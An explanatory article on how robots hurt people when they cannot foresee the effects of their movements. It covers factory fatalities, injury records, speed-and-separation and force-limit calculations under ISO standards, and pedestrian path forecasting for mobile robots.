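# How robots hurt people and damage things when they cannot foresee the effects of their actions

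## What it means for a robot to anticipate a consequence

Some robots injure people or damage property because they move without a usable prediction of what the movement will do. A robot anticipates a consequence when it predicts what an action will cause early enough, and well enough, to change which action it chooses. It can fail to do this even when every motor and circuit works as designed.

The machines concerned are factory arms, warehouse vehicles, delivery robots on pavements, robotaxis (cars that carry passengers without a driver), humanoids, and household machines such as robot vacuum cleaners. All of them move near people. In their 2009 book *Moral Machines*, the ethicist Wendell Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen write "(ro)bots" to include software agents as well. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Moral Machines* objects that this groups very different things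 together, since software operates in a simpler environment, where designers can log and tag every record a program touches. The objection seems right for accidents, because nobody can tag everything in a physical setting such as a kitchen.

### A death in 1984

On 21 July 1984 a hydraulic robot at a die-casting company in the United States pinned a 34-year-old operator against a steel pole. The *Fatal Accident Summary Report* from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) describes the robot's 27-step program, which took about a minute. The robot pulled a casting out of the machine, dipped it in a quench tank, inserted it in a trim press and started again. The operator had fifteen years in the trade and had finished a course on the robot three weeks earlier. He went inside the safety rail, probably to blow scrap metal off the floor with an air gun. The rail had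 an interlocked gate, but also a 32-inch opening at one end and a 19-inch gap at the other.

The rear of the robot pinned the operator against a pole. Installers put up such poles to limit the arm's travel if it goes out of control. The robot stalled against his chest and kept pressing. A colleague at the next machine heard the air hose hissing for ten to fifteen minutes before he went to look. The operator died five days later.

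NIOSH concluded that the major factor may have been the man's own behaviour, since his instructors had trained him not to enter and his workmates had warned him. That may explain why he was there, but the machine kept moving because its sensors did not detect him. According to a second NIOSH document, *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984), the system had an interlock at the entry point and no other working device to detect a person. Because a man who comes in through a gap leaves the gate shut, the controller received no signal that anyone was inside.

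To protect the man, the controller would have needed to detect that someone was behind the robot and predict that its next movement would leave too little room for a person between its rear end and the pole. It would also have needed a rule that put preventing a crushed chest above saving a minute of production, and a command that would keep the man safe, such as holding still. None of this requires much intelligence. The robot did not release him even when it stalled, a fairly clear sign that something was blocking its movement. Similar accidents have continued. Between 2020 and 2022, OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, issued a citation for a death in which a robot completed an automated cycle and pinned an employee against a guardrail.

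### Four ways of choosing the next movement

The 1984 robot ran a fixed program, which involves no prediction by the machine. The programmer predicted once, at installation, that the space would be empty on every cycle, and the robot repeated the movement whether or not that was still true.

A reactive rule ties a movement to a sensor reading, such as stopping when something comes within half a metre. *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* (Blum, Winfield and Hafner, 2018) says that mobile robots working among people usually rely on very low speed, lights or alarms, and proximity sensors that bring them to a complete halt. It points out that safety then depends largely on the intelligence of the human, who has to notice the robot. The designer of such a rule predicts that halting will prevent harm, but the robot never checks that prediction against the scene. Some reactive rules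 aren't designed to prevent harm at all. *Friskier robots can be riskier robots*, an article in the workplace safety trade magazine ISHN, describes an employee who entered a robot cage with the power still on to free a jammed arm. The employee tripped an electric eye, and the arm cycled, struck the employee's own arm and injected it with grease. The sensor and the rule both worked, since the rule was to move the arm whenever the beam was tripped, no matter who tripped it.

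A robot can also plan with an internal model, a representation of itself and its surroundings that it runs forward to predict what happens next. In *Robots with Internal Models*, Winfield (2014) explains that a robot can use such a model to predict what would happen if it carried out an action, and to choose among several possible actions. His "consequence engine" simulates each candidate action and scores the result for safety. What a robot can foresee depends on what its designers put into the model. As Winfield notes, control engineers have long used predictive models, but these are typically equations for the machine alone that treat the surroundings only as disturbances. Such a model can predict how far a loaded arm will overshoot without representing any people the arm might hit.

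A policy turns sensor readings into the robot's next movement. In a learned policy, a neural network does this after training on human demonstrations or by trial and error. Vision-language-action models are learned policies that take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements directly. It is harder to say what such a network predicts. If it learned from demonstrations, it reproduces what careful people did in similar scenes, so it inherits some of their caution there, but nothing guarantees caution in other scenes. If it learned by trial and error, past consequences shaped it, but only the ones its training signal scored. Many of these networks output a short sequence of future movements at once, which forecasts how the robot's own limbs will move but not what they will do to a glass or a hand. Some developers also train a world model, which learns from data to predict future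 observations from present ones and an action. It adds anticipation only if the robot or a separate check uses its predictions before the robot moves.

Winfield borrows a classification of creatures from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. "Darwinian" creatures adapt only through natural selection, "Skinnerian" ones try actions out physically and keep what worked, and "Popperian" ones test actions in an internal model and discard the bad ones before acting. Winfield places robots with internal models among the Popperians. By the same reasoning, a fixed program is roughly Darwinian, since it improves only when somebody rewrites it, and a policy trained by physical trial and error is Skinnerian. Blum and colleagues add that Skinnerian learning works only if the creature survives its experiments. A heavy robot that learns this way may also endanger the lives of people nearby.

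Real machines mix these methods. A robotaxi may plan its route through traffic with a predictive model and also have a reactive emergency brake, so anyone studying an accident has to determine which part commanded the movement that did the damage.

### Four points of failure

Between a hazard and a harmless outcome a robot has to get four things right, and an accident can start at any of them.

1. The robot does not perceive the hazard. The 1984 robot had no working sensor that could register a man who had bypassed the gate.
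2. The robot does not predict the harm. A warehouse robot detects a worker dashing past, stops dead as its obstacle rule demands, and the worker runs into it.
3. The robot does not count the harm as a cost. A household robot's model shows its elbow sweeping a glass off the table, but its objective scores only the cup it has to fetch.
4. The robot has no safe action left. A self-driving car detects a boy chasing a ball when it can no longer brake in time, and the only way round him leads into a parked car with someone inside.

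The warehouse and car examples are hypothetical cases from Scheutz's *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, and the glass example is also an illustration. Another of Scheutz's examples is harder to classify. A cat jumps onto a stationary robot vacuum cleaner, the machine starts up, and the frightened cat leaps off and sprains its ankle. The failure is one of perception if no sensor registered the cat, but one of prediction if a sensor registered the weight on the lid and the software inferred nothing from it. Accident reports will often lack the information needed to tell which failure occurred. Scheutz adds that a robot cannot learn from harm it doesn't register, so the vacuum cleaner could repeat the accident.

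The right repair depends on whether the robot failed to predict the harm or predicted it and gave it no weight. A better cost function would not have helped the man in 1984, because the robot's calculation never included any harm to him. Where the calculation does include the harm but gives it no weight, a list of forbidden actions is a weaker fix than it looks. Scheutz describes an engineer who forbids a harmful action, so the robot stands still. Standing still is harmful in some situations, so the engineer forbids that too. Eventually the robot faces a situation in which every option is forbidden. The engineer could let it fall back on the action with the highest utility, but if the utility function leaves out injury, that may be the worst action available. In one of Scheutz's examples, a robot calls for help and waits beside a badly wounded person when it could have carried the person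 to hospital, because carrying uses too much energy.

When every action is unsafe, Winfield's evaluator can rate how dangerous each one is, instead of just labelling it "safe" or "unsafe", and the controller can then take the least dangerous one. This partly solves the problem, but many such cases probably result from an earlier failure. The car that cannot stop for the boy might have been able to avoid the danger two seconds earlier by driving more slowly past a pavement where children were playing.

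### Why a correct description may not stop the arm

In many recent robots, a language model serves as the planner, the part that breaks an instruction into steps. Given a photograph of a kitchen, the model may well write that a pan handle sticks out over the edge of the stove and that a toddler could pull the pan down. The same robot can still snag that handle with its forearm, because a different part of the robot moves the arm, and that part may never have received what the model wrote.

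Suppose someone asks a robot for the cup behind the pan. The planner processes an image, takes a second or more to produce text, and sends a step such as "pick up the cup". A controller, or a learned policy, combines that step with a stream of sensor readings and sends commands to the motors, often a new one every few milliseconds. The planner's message typically names a skill and a target. It can't include a warning such as "mind the handle" unless a designer provided for one. The message can also become outdated while the robot is moving. A forearm moving at one metre per second travels a millimetre in each millisecond of control, but two metres in the two seconds that a planner might take to reconsider. If a toddler walks up after the planner has finished, the only evidence of the hazard is in sensor readings that the planner has not processed.

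Vision-language-action models can do without the message because a single network maps images to movements. But training on demonstrations pushes the network to reproduce the demonstrated movements, and a fact about pan handles that it could output as text may not affect its movements. How often such facts do affect its movements has to be measured, and will vary with the training data.

Even before language models, robots could act faster than they could simulate the consequences. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a laboratory robot that executed its actions at ten cycles a second, while the simulation that looked for danger updated only about twice a second. The simulation had to run on an external laptop, even though the robot was tiny and its arena was bare. Winfield also cites a much more complex humanoid whose internal simulation, running on workstation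 hardware, took about four seconds to simulate one second.

Designers can build the slow judgement into the fast layer ahead of time, as a speed limit or a region the arm must not enter. They can also add a safety filter, a separate check that overrides any command that would lead to a state from which the robot cannot avoid harm. Scheutz doubts that decisions can be worked out beforehand. He grants that it may be possible in limited domains, but unforeseen situations keep arising in an open world.

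### What these harms assume

A robot can crush a hand if it is heavy or fast enough to hurt, a person is within reach, and there is a failure at one of the four points above. Much of the public argument about dangerous machines concerns a different, long-run risk, in which a system has goals of its own, pursues them against human wishes, and is capable enough to succeed. Anyone who argues for that risk has to explain how the goals would arise and why people could not correct them in time, whereas a crushed hand requires no such explanation.

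Several writers on robot ethics distinguish the harm that ordinary robots can do from takeover scenarios. Scheutz says that simple social robots can already harm their owners, so there is no need to imagine a Terminator. In *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006), Allen, Wallach and Smit set takeover scenarios aside and discuss industrial robots that had already injured and killed people, as well as the first robotic vacuum cleaners, hospital couriers and museum guides. According to Philosophy Now's review of *Moral Machines*, Wallach and Allen later predicted that a computer system making a decision without human oversight would cause a catastrophe within a few years. Their prediction assumes nothing about the system's motives.

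Allen and colleagues also called it a safe bet that the doomsdays shown in films would not arrive on schedule. The analysis of accidents rests on different premises and does not depend on that prediction. Records of factory injuries also provide little evidence about how a far more capable system would behave.

### Where the idea comes from

Blum and colleagues trace the idea that safe action depends on a model of its results to the psychologist Kenneth Craik. He proposed in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of the world in its head can try out alternatives and "react to future situations before they arise". In *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), Weld and Etzioni drew on the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's rule against harming humans to ask computer scientists how to formalise harm and how an agent can avoid harmful actions without an impossible amount of computation.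 Winfield says a 2006 experiment by Vaughan and Zuluaga was perhaps the first to show a robot using a model of itself to anticipate and avoid unsafe actions.

The version of this idea that roboticists in this field quote comes from machine ethics. Winfield and colleagues open their 2014 paper with a passage stating that trust in multipurpose machines takes more than ordinary product safety, and that a system meant to minimise harm must be "'cognisant' of possible harmful consequences of its actions" and choose its actions accordingly. They credit the passage to "Wendell and Allen", mistakenly using Wendell Wallach's first name, but their reference list gives the source as Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines*. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015) give the names correctly in their workshop slides, *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*.

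Allen, Wallach and Iva Smit had published nearly the same sentences in 2006, before the book appeared, so Smit shares the credit for them. The book's wording is more careful. The 2006 article says the system "must be cognizant" of the harm it may do, whereas the book puts "cognizant" in quotation marks and acknowledges that such terms may apply to machines only as metaphors. The 2006 article also includes a step in the argument that the 2014 quotation omits. A machine that causes harm in ignorance may be no more to blame than a toaster that catches fire, but when the machine is complex, its lack of blame does not protect the people it might hurt. Designers also cannot foresee every effect themselves, because hundreds of engineers build the parts and possibly none of them understands how the whole will respond to something new.

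The Notre Dame reviewer thinks Wallach and Allen pass too quickly over alternatives to making the robot predict consequences. People can keep robots apart from most humans, as factories and mines do, or keep a responsible person in control. The reviewer describes a lift as a sort of robot train that never has to choose whom to run over, because its shaft keeps everyone out of the way. This objection is good where people can be kept out of a robot's way, but weaker for a delivery robot on a pavement, or for the machines that Blum and colleagues have in mind, which would need to move fast through a crowd in an emergency. Separation was still possible at the die-casting company, where the employer put up a cyclone fence after the death to close the gaps in the rail.

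## Robots that do not predict at all: factory injuries, stopping distances and force limits

A factory robot that repeats a fixed program has no model of people. It can avoid hurting them only if someone keeps them out of its path, or if a sensor slows or stops it when they come near. Engineers have worked out both methods in detail, and neither requires prediction. In most recorded US deaths involving robots, the robot was moving under its own power when it hit someone, often a person who had come to repair it.

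### Two deaths, in 1979 and 2018

Robert Williams, aged 25, helped to run the parts store at Ford's casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, a five-storey robotic system in which one-ton carts with mechanical arms carried castings to and from the shelves. In January 1979 he climbed into the racks to fetch parts by hand, because the system was giving wrong stock readings or, by another account, retrieving parts too slowly. Sullivan, a Michigan appeal judge who later dealt with part of the litigation, wrote that Williams had gone to the third level to investigate a malfunction. One of the carts struck him from behind and crushed him. The robot carried on working, and nobody found him for half an hour. His was the first robot-related death in the United States, according to *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023).

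Williams's family sued Litton Industries, which had built the system, and in 1983 a jury awarded his estate $10 million after concluding there were too few safety measures. Litton later settled without admitting negligence and tried to recover its costs from Ford. It argued that Ford had not sent Williams to Litton's training and had let him into the racks without lockout/tagout, in which a worker cuts off a machine's energy supply and locks the switch so that nobody can restart it. The Michigan courts rejected the claim because Litton had already settled.

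On 29 March 2018, a 63-year-old employee went into a cell with three robots to adjust a sensor. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, an entry in a public register of robot accidents, gives the account from OSHA's files. The employee made the adjustment, then told the operator to restart the equipment so that the employee could watch it run and confirm the repair. The robots completed two cycles without incident. During the third, the employee stepped into the area around one of them. The robot came down on the employee's head and pushed the head onto a jig (a fixture that holds a workpiece), where a probe pierced the skull.

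Both people went in because something was wrong with the machine, and both robots apparently moved as they would have in an empty space. That suggests a failure of perception, since neither account mentions a sensor that detected the person. But the 2018 account is only a few sentences long and leaves out why the employee stepped forward, whether the operator could see that area, and whether a working sensor should have stopped the robot. The two uneventful cycles may also have contributed. OSHA's technical manual on industrial robots lists over-familiarity as the most common human error, because people who know a machine well put themselves in dangerous positions while programming or repairing it.

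### Robots that stop and wait for a signal

A robot that has stopped because of a fault can look the same as one with no power. In June 2016 Regina Elsea, aged 20, and three co-workers entered a robot cell at a car-parts factory in Cusseta, Alabama, to clear a sensor fault. The robot turned on and crushed her. The Star's *Robot crushes 20-year-old worker to death at car parts supplier's facility* (2023) reports that her employer pleaded guilty in 2020 and had to pay $1.5 million in fines and restitution. Prosecutors noted that OSHA's standards require employers to cut a machine's power before anyone services it, even to clear a sensor fault.

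Sometimes the victim sets off the movement. OSHA describes a service worker who wiped the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The dirty reflector had kept the robot stopped, so cleaning it caused the sensor to send the signal to resume, and the robot struck the worker. NIOSH reports that in a Nebraska factory in 1999, a 23-year-old operator's foot tripped a light sensor, and a robotic platform came down and crushed his skull.

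Accidents of this kind probably make up a large share of the total. *Identifying human robot interaction (HRI) incident archetypes* uses network analysis to group 303 accident reports, and more than 60% of them fall into the group labelled "unexpected activation". Of the 41 deaths that Layne found, 24 involved maintenance. He could identify the type of maintenance in 17 of those 24, and in 12 of the 17 the person was freeing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

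Lockout/tagout would prevent many of these deaths, and it works however little the robot can sense or predict. But workers can't check whether a repair has worked while the robot has no power, and the employee who died in 2018 wanted to do exactly that. For work that needs both power and a person inside, OSHA recommends manual mode, which limits the robot to 250 millimetres per second. The worker also holds an enabling device, a switch that permits movement only while the worker keeps it in its middle position. In manual mode the worker still has to anticipate what the robot will do, but the low speed gives them time, because the arm travels about 12 centimetres in the half second that a startled person might need to react.

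People skip these steps when they are in a hurry, and OSHA lists time pressure among the sources of robot accidents. The plant where the die-cast operator died in 1984 ran around the clock, and NIOSH notes that its employees had been working six and occasionally seven days a week. He was probably clearing scrap from the floor, which, according to the CDC account, another employee usually did while the robot was on hold. Nobody knows whether work pressure led him to do it himself with the robot running.

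### What the injury records can establish

Layne looked for robot-related deaths in the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, a US government file that combines death certificates, news reports, investigations and other documents. The census had no separate code for robots, so he searched its short written descriptions for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read each result to confirm that a robot was involved. He found 41 deaths from 1992 to 2017. In 32 of them (78%), the robot made contact with the person while moving under its own power, and 34 (83%) involved robots fixed in one place.

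Deaths hardly changed, with 19 in the first thirteen years and 22 in the next thirteen, while annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. Showing that each robot became much safer would require the number of people working near robots in the United States, which Layne did not have.

Severe but mostly non-fatal injuries show a different pattern. Employers must report amputations, hospital admissions and some other serious outcomes to OSHA. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents in these reports between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots were involved in 54, which mainly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots, and the typical injury was a broken leg or foot. They concluded that guards and collision-avoidance systems need to detect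 individual hands and feet, which is harder than detecting that someone has entered a cell.

Most robot injuries are much milder. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, searched the state insurer's records and found 2,399 claims that might involve robots. Three reviewers read each one and confirmed 1,076. In 85% of these claims, the worker needed only medical care or missed no more than seven days. Six workers who could never return to any job accounted for about half of the total cost.

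Claims fell by 51% over the twenty years, and Suresh and colleagues think that better safety standards may have contributed. That explanation is plausible but weakly supported, because they lacked the reliable employee counts needed to calculate injury rates, and a shrinking factory workforce would also reduce claims. The period also ended in 2020, when the pandemic closed many factories for part of the year.

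They also classify 76% of the claims as involving "collaborative" robots, but many of these were probably ordinary industrial robots that a worker loaded or tended. Their category covers applications such as welding, assembly and material handling, and the records begin in 2001, years before the light, padded arms that many readers associate with the term, sold for work beside people, were common.

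Keyword searches miss some accidents and pick up others that have little to do with robots. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "Robot" list 20 accidents from January 2019 to February 2024. One is a death from natural causes, and another is a burn from an electrical arc when a wrench touched a live part. Reviewers can remove such cases by reading the descriptions, but they never see an accident if the robot is described only as a "manipulator" and that word was not a search term. Layne did not search for it, and he expects that his method missed deaths. He also treats his maintenance figures as minimums because the earlier descriptions were shorter. Maintenance appears in 42% of the deaths up to 2004 and 73% of the later ones, but the difference may reflect more detailed descriptions.

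These records rarely show whether a robot with better foresight would have avoided the injury. In Ohio the robot had no power in 202 of the 1,076 claims, so its predictions could not have mattered. A fifth of the claims were for overexertion, such as straining a back while lifting parts, and another tenth were for falls, slips and trips. Something struck the worker in 301 claims and caught or compressed the worker in 144. Those claims, 41% of the total, probably include most of the cases in which a forecast might have helped. The descriptions are too short to show which ones, at one to three sentences each, and more than half don't indicate whether the robot had a cage.

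### Injuries from the pace of work

Robots can also raise injury rates without hitting anyone. In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran compared Amazon warehouses with and without robots. The robotic sites had about 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more minor ones. The suspected cause of the increase is the pace of work. When robots bring shelves to workers, the workers walk less and repeat the same picking movement more often, sometimes to meet a higher target. A robot that predicted every worker's position perfectly would not reduce that strain, and might increase it by delivering shelves faster.

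Robots can also prevent injuries by taking over dangerous or heavy tasks. EHS Today's *Industrial Robots Can Reduce Injuries* (2024) reports that an increase of 1.34 robots per thousand workers is associated with 1.2 fewer injuries per hundred full-time workers. Suresh and colleagues cite German research that links robots to a 4% decline in the physical intensity of jobs and a 5% decline in disability. But a site's overall injury rate is a poor test of whether its robots can avoid collisions, because total injuries can fall even if a robot could still crush someone who walks behind it.

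### Keeping enough distance to stop

Engineers can keep a robot from hitting people without forecasting what any particular person will do. They assume that the person will walk straight at the robot, and they make the robot slow down or stop early enough for that case. This method is speed and separation monitoring. It depends on the protective separation distance, the smallest gap at which the robot can still stop before contact. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives the standard formula:

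S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and brakes.
- S_r is the distance the robot covers while it reacts, before braking begins.
- S_s is the distance the robot covers while braking.
- C is the intrusion distance, which is how far part of a body can enter the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.
- Z_d is the uncertainty in the measured position of the person.
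- Z_r is the uncertainty in the robot's own position.

*A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) gives the first three terms as integrals of speed over time. If the speeds stay constant, S_h is the person's speed times the sum of the reaction and stopping times, and S_r is the robot's speed times its reaction time.

A robot moving at 1 metre per second might need 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop. According to *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021), engineers must assume that a person walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second if the system does not measure the person's speed. In the 0.4 seconds before the robot stops, the person covers 0.64 metres. The robot covers 0.1 metres while reacting and, if it brakes evenly, another 0.15 metres at an average of 0.5 metres per second. Adding an intrusion distance of 0.2 metres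 and a total uncertainty of 0.1 metres gives 1.19 metres.

More than half of that distance comes from the person's walking. Slowing the robot therefore helps mainly by shortening the time it needs to stop. If better brakes halved the stopping time in the example to 0.15 seconds, the distance would fall to about 0.9 metres, mostly because the person would have less time to approach.

The result depends on accurate stopping figures. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* gives an example for a much faster robot, with a top speed of 5 metres per second, a reaction time of 4 milliseconds and a stopping time of 100 milliseconds. The result is 0.236 metres, before adding the intrusion distance and the uncertainty about the person. That total includes a stopping distance of only 50 millimetres, but a robot braking evenly from 5 metres per second in 100 milliseconds would travel 250 millimetres,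 making the total about 0.44 metres. The stopping figures may be for a slower movement. An installer who took such figures from a data sheet could set the boundary 20 centimetres too close, so employers need to measure how the actual robot stops with its actual load.

Engineers can also turn the formula round and calculate how fast the robot may move at a given gap. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) does this for a robot with constant deceleration:

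v_max = √(v_h² + (aT)² − 2a(C − S)) − aT − v_h

Here v_h is the person's speed, a is the robot's deceleration, T is its reaction time, S is the current gap, and C covers all the sensing uncertainty. With the figures from the first example, the robot may move at up to 1 metre per second when the gap is 1.19 metres. At 0.8 metres the limit is about 0.5 metres per second, and at 0.5 metres the robot must nearly stop, with a limit of 0.07 metres per second.

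Factories usually use simpler equipment than this. Many surround the robot with a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the robot when anyone crosses it, as *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes. The cells in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) use a horizontal laser scanner with two zones. The robot slows in proportion to the remaining distance when a person enters the outer zone, and stops when the person reaches the inner zone. A scanner near the floor detects legs, but a reaching hand can be well ahead of them. If the hand can be 0.85 metres ahead, C is 0.85 metres and the total in the first example becomes 1.84 metres.

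Designing for a fixed worst case slows production. The robot stops as readily for someone walking past as for someone walking towards it. According to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, factories that choose one constant speed usually set it for the most restrictive collision possible at that workplace, which makes every cycle longer. Delivery vehicles and other robots may also need to enter the space, according to *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, and a system that can't tell them from people has to slow down for them too.

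People can approach faster than the assumed walking speed. A person running at 3 metres per second covers 1.2 metres during the 0.4 seconds in the first example, which raises the required distance to 1.75 metres. Someone who trips may also exceed the assumed speed. In either case, the robot may still be moving when the two touch.

### Limiting the force of a collision

Where people need to work within reach of a moving robot, engineers can allow contact but keep it mild, an approach called power and force limiting. OSHA describes two ways to do this. A manufacturer can build a robot that carries so little weight or moves so slowly that a collision transfers little energy. A heavier robot can instead use sensors in its joints to detect unusual resistance and then slow or stop, with its speed limited to keep the first impact small.

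The speed limit comes from treating the body as a spring. Just before impact, the energy available for the collision is half the combined mass term μ times the square of the relative speed. The spring compresses until it has absorbed that energy, and at that moment the force is greatest. If k is the stiffness of the body region, the stored energy is the square of the force divided by 2k. Setting the two amounts equal gives the highest permissible speed:

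v_max = F_max / √(μk)

The term μ combines the mass of the body region, m_H, with the effective mass of the robot, m_R, so that 1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R. For a simple estimate, engineers take m_R as half the mass of the robot's moving parts plus the mass of whatever it carries.

ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 technical specification for collaborative robots, contains values for different parts of the body. For the chest it gives a mass of 40 kilograms, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a force limit of 140 newtons for someone who is trapped. The limit doubles to 280 newtons for a brief knock that the person can recoil from. A robot with 20 kilograms of moving parts and a 2-kilogram load has an effective mass of 12 kilograms. The reduced mass of the robot and chest, μ, is then about 9.2 kilograms, and the highest permissible speed is about 0.58 metres per second. With a 10-kilogram load, that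 speed falls to about 0.49 metres per second.

An arm that is safe at 1 metre per second when everyone is more than 1.2 metres away would have to slow to about 0.58 metres per second before it could be allowed to touch someone's chest. That limit is a relative speed, so the arm has to move even more slowly if the person is leaning towards it. According to OSHA, many installations combine the two methods and run the robot fast until a person comes near.

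The force limits aim to prevent pain as well as injury, which leaves some margin before serious harm. Even with these limits, OSHA says installers must prevent or avoid contact with sensitive regions such as the face, temples and throat. The formula applies to collisions in which the person is free to move. If the robot traps a person against a pole, its motors can keep pushing after the energy of the impact is spent, so that force needs a separate limit. The 1984 robot kept pressing on the operator's chest after it stalled, so a speed limit alone might not have saved him.

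Because the spring model is a simplification, installers also measure real contacts. They put an instrument with a spring and a soft covering in the robot's path and record the force and pressure when the robot hits it. They can then check whether a particular movement with a particular tool stays within the limits. The test is of little use for a robot that chooses new movements each day, because installers would first have to find the worst of those movements.

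### The 2025 edition of ISO 10218

The rules for both methods are now in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots. Under the previous edition, from 2011, the detailed formulas and body limits were in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the distance formulas are now in Annex L, which is normative, so anyone who uses the distance method and claims to follow the standard must apply them. The procedure for measuring force and pressure is now in Annex N, which is informative and so serves as guidance.

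The new edition also links separation monitoring more explicitly to functional safety, the discipline of making sure that a safety function still works when a component fails. This matters because the calculation above assumes a working scanner. If the scanner fails and reports an empty room, the robot will run at full speed even if the calculated distance is correct.

OSHA's manual still explains the methods using the older 2012 and 2016 US versions of these documents, so inspectors and factories may refer to different editions for some time, although the basic physics is the same. The extent of an employer's legal duty to assess the risk is a separate question from what the standard contains.

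### Sharp tools, falling loads and dangerous stops

A force limit protects people only if the robot touches them with something blunt. A push of 280 newtons over a ten-square-centimetre pad produces a pressure of 28 newtons per square centimetre. Over an edge with a tenth of a square centimetre in contact, it produces 2,800, which is why the specification limits pressure as well as force. Installers can round off corners and add padding, but a blade has to stay sharp to cut. Neither limit protects against heat, since a welding torch burns even with a slow, gentle touch. OSHA's list includes a February 2019 case in which a robotic arm pinned an employee against a heated mould. OSHA warns that even a robot that can lift only 3 kilograms can be very dangerous in some uses. The danger depends largely on the tool and the surroundings.

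The separation distance covers the robot's own travel while it stops, but a part that slips out of the gripper keeps moving after the arm has stopped. If the part leaves the gripper horizontally at 3 metres per second from a height of 1.5 metres, it lands about 1.7 metres away and may then roll or bounce. Grinding wheels and other tools can also break and throw fragments. A light curtain detects people but cannot stop flying objects, so guarding against these hazards takes a solid barrier or, for held parts, a gripper that keeps its grip when its power fails.

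Both methods also treat stopping as safe, which is true of most arms bolted to a factory floor but less true of a robot holding something heavy over a person. On a hydraulic machine, a burst line can remove the pressure that holds the arm up, and OSHA lists the arm dropping on a worker as a possible result. A two-legged robot may fall if someone cuts its power.

Stopping is also the wrong response once a robot has trapped someone, as in 1984. A designer can program a robot to reverse after any unexpected contact, which will often free the person. But reversing may crush a second person standing behind the arm. To choose between holding still and reversing, the robot would need to detect where both people are and predict what each option would do to them.

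## Predicting where people will move

The stopping-distance formula for factory robots assumes that anyone nearby will walk straight at the machine. A delivery robot that assumed this would get stuck on a busy pavement, because the robot in the earlier example needed a gap of about 1.2 metres when moving at 1 metre per second, and it would rarely find one in a crowd of one person per square metre. Robots that travel among people therefore forecast where each person is heading, so that they can pass close behind someone who is walking away and wait for someone who is about to cross. A wrong forecast can hurt someone, and in 2018 one contributed to a woman's death in Tempe, Arizona.

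### From detection to a choice of motion

A robot of this kind typically goes through five steps, many times a second.

1. It detects people, usually in camera images, and measures how far away they are. Many robots do this with lidar, which times the reflections of laser light.
2. It tracks them, by matching each person in the new image to the same person in earlier ones. The result is a history of positions, from which the software works out speed and direction.
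3. It classifies what it is tracking. A self-driving car has to tell pedestrians from cyclists and vehicles, because they tend to move differently.
4. It projects one or more paths that each person might take over the next few seconds.
5. It chooses a motion that makes progress and stays clear of those paths. The motion planner, which is separate from the planner that handles instructions, does this part.

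The robot carries out only the first fraction of a second of the chosen motion, then repeats the process with new sensor readings. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested a four-legged robot whose software locates people ten times a second and runs the motion planner fifty times a second. A neural network predicts each person's next twelve positions from their last eight.

Predicting a person's movement repeatedly corrects many errors, because each forecast only has to hold until the next one replaces it. This helps a light, slow robot most, because it can stop quickly. A car that needs two seconds to stop depends on a forecast that is right for at least two seconds.

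### Straight lines and learned forecasts

The simplest forecast is that a person will keep walking at the same speed in the same direction. If the person is at position c₀ with velocity v₀, the predicted position after t seconds is c₀ + v₀t.

The motion planner in *SANDO* (2026) estimates acceleration to follow people more accurately, but ignores it when projecting their paths, because an error in acceleration causes a forecast error that grows with the square of time. An error of δv in the velocity puts the forecast out by δv·t, while an error of δa in the acceleration puts it out by ½δa·t². If the velocity is wrong by 0.2 metres per second, the forecast is 0.4 metres out after two seconds and 0.8 metres out after four. If the acceleration is wrong by 0.5 metres per second squared, the forecast is 1 metre out after two seconds and 4 metres out after four. Errors in acceleration are common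 because the tracker has to infer it from small changes in noisy positions.

Predictions that assume people will keep walking in a straight line at a constant speed are wrong when people stop or turn. If someone walking at 1.4 metres per second stops at the kerb, two seconds later they will be 2.8 metres short of the predicted position.

A neural network trained on recordings of pedestrians can learn that people slow down at kerbs and walk round each other. It can also output several possible paths, which helps when someone walking towards a pillar might pass it on either side, since an average of the two paths goes through the pillar. *SICNav-Diffusion* (Samavi, Lem and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and refines it in steps into plausible paths. The model forecasts everyone's paths together, because separate forecasts can have two people walking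 through each other.

Researchers often score such networks on the best of several forecasts, which overstates their accuracy in use. Samavi and colleagues gave theirs 3.2 seconds of movement from a standard set of pedestrian recordings and had it predict the next 4.8 seconds. The best of 20 forecasts for the whole group was off by 0.35 metres on average and 0.66 metres at the end. A robot can't pick the best forecast, because nobody knows which one it is until the people have moved. Those figures also come from a version with 100 refinement steps, which may be too slow for a moving robot, while the version on the robot used two.

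*Legs Over Arms* (2026) reports both kinds of score for recordings made from a robot's viewpoint. The best of several forecasts was off by 0.39 metres on average, but the one the network rated most likely was off by 0.71 metres. When the network also received the positions of people's legs, the error of its top-rated forecast fell to 0.61 metres. Adding only upper-body positions raised that error to 0.83 metres, so more information about a person doesn't always help.

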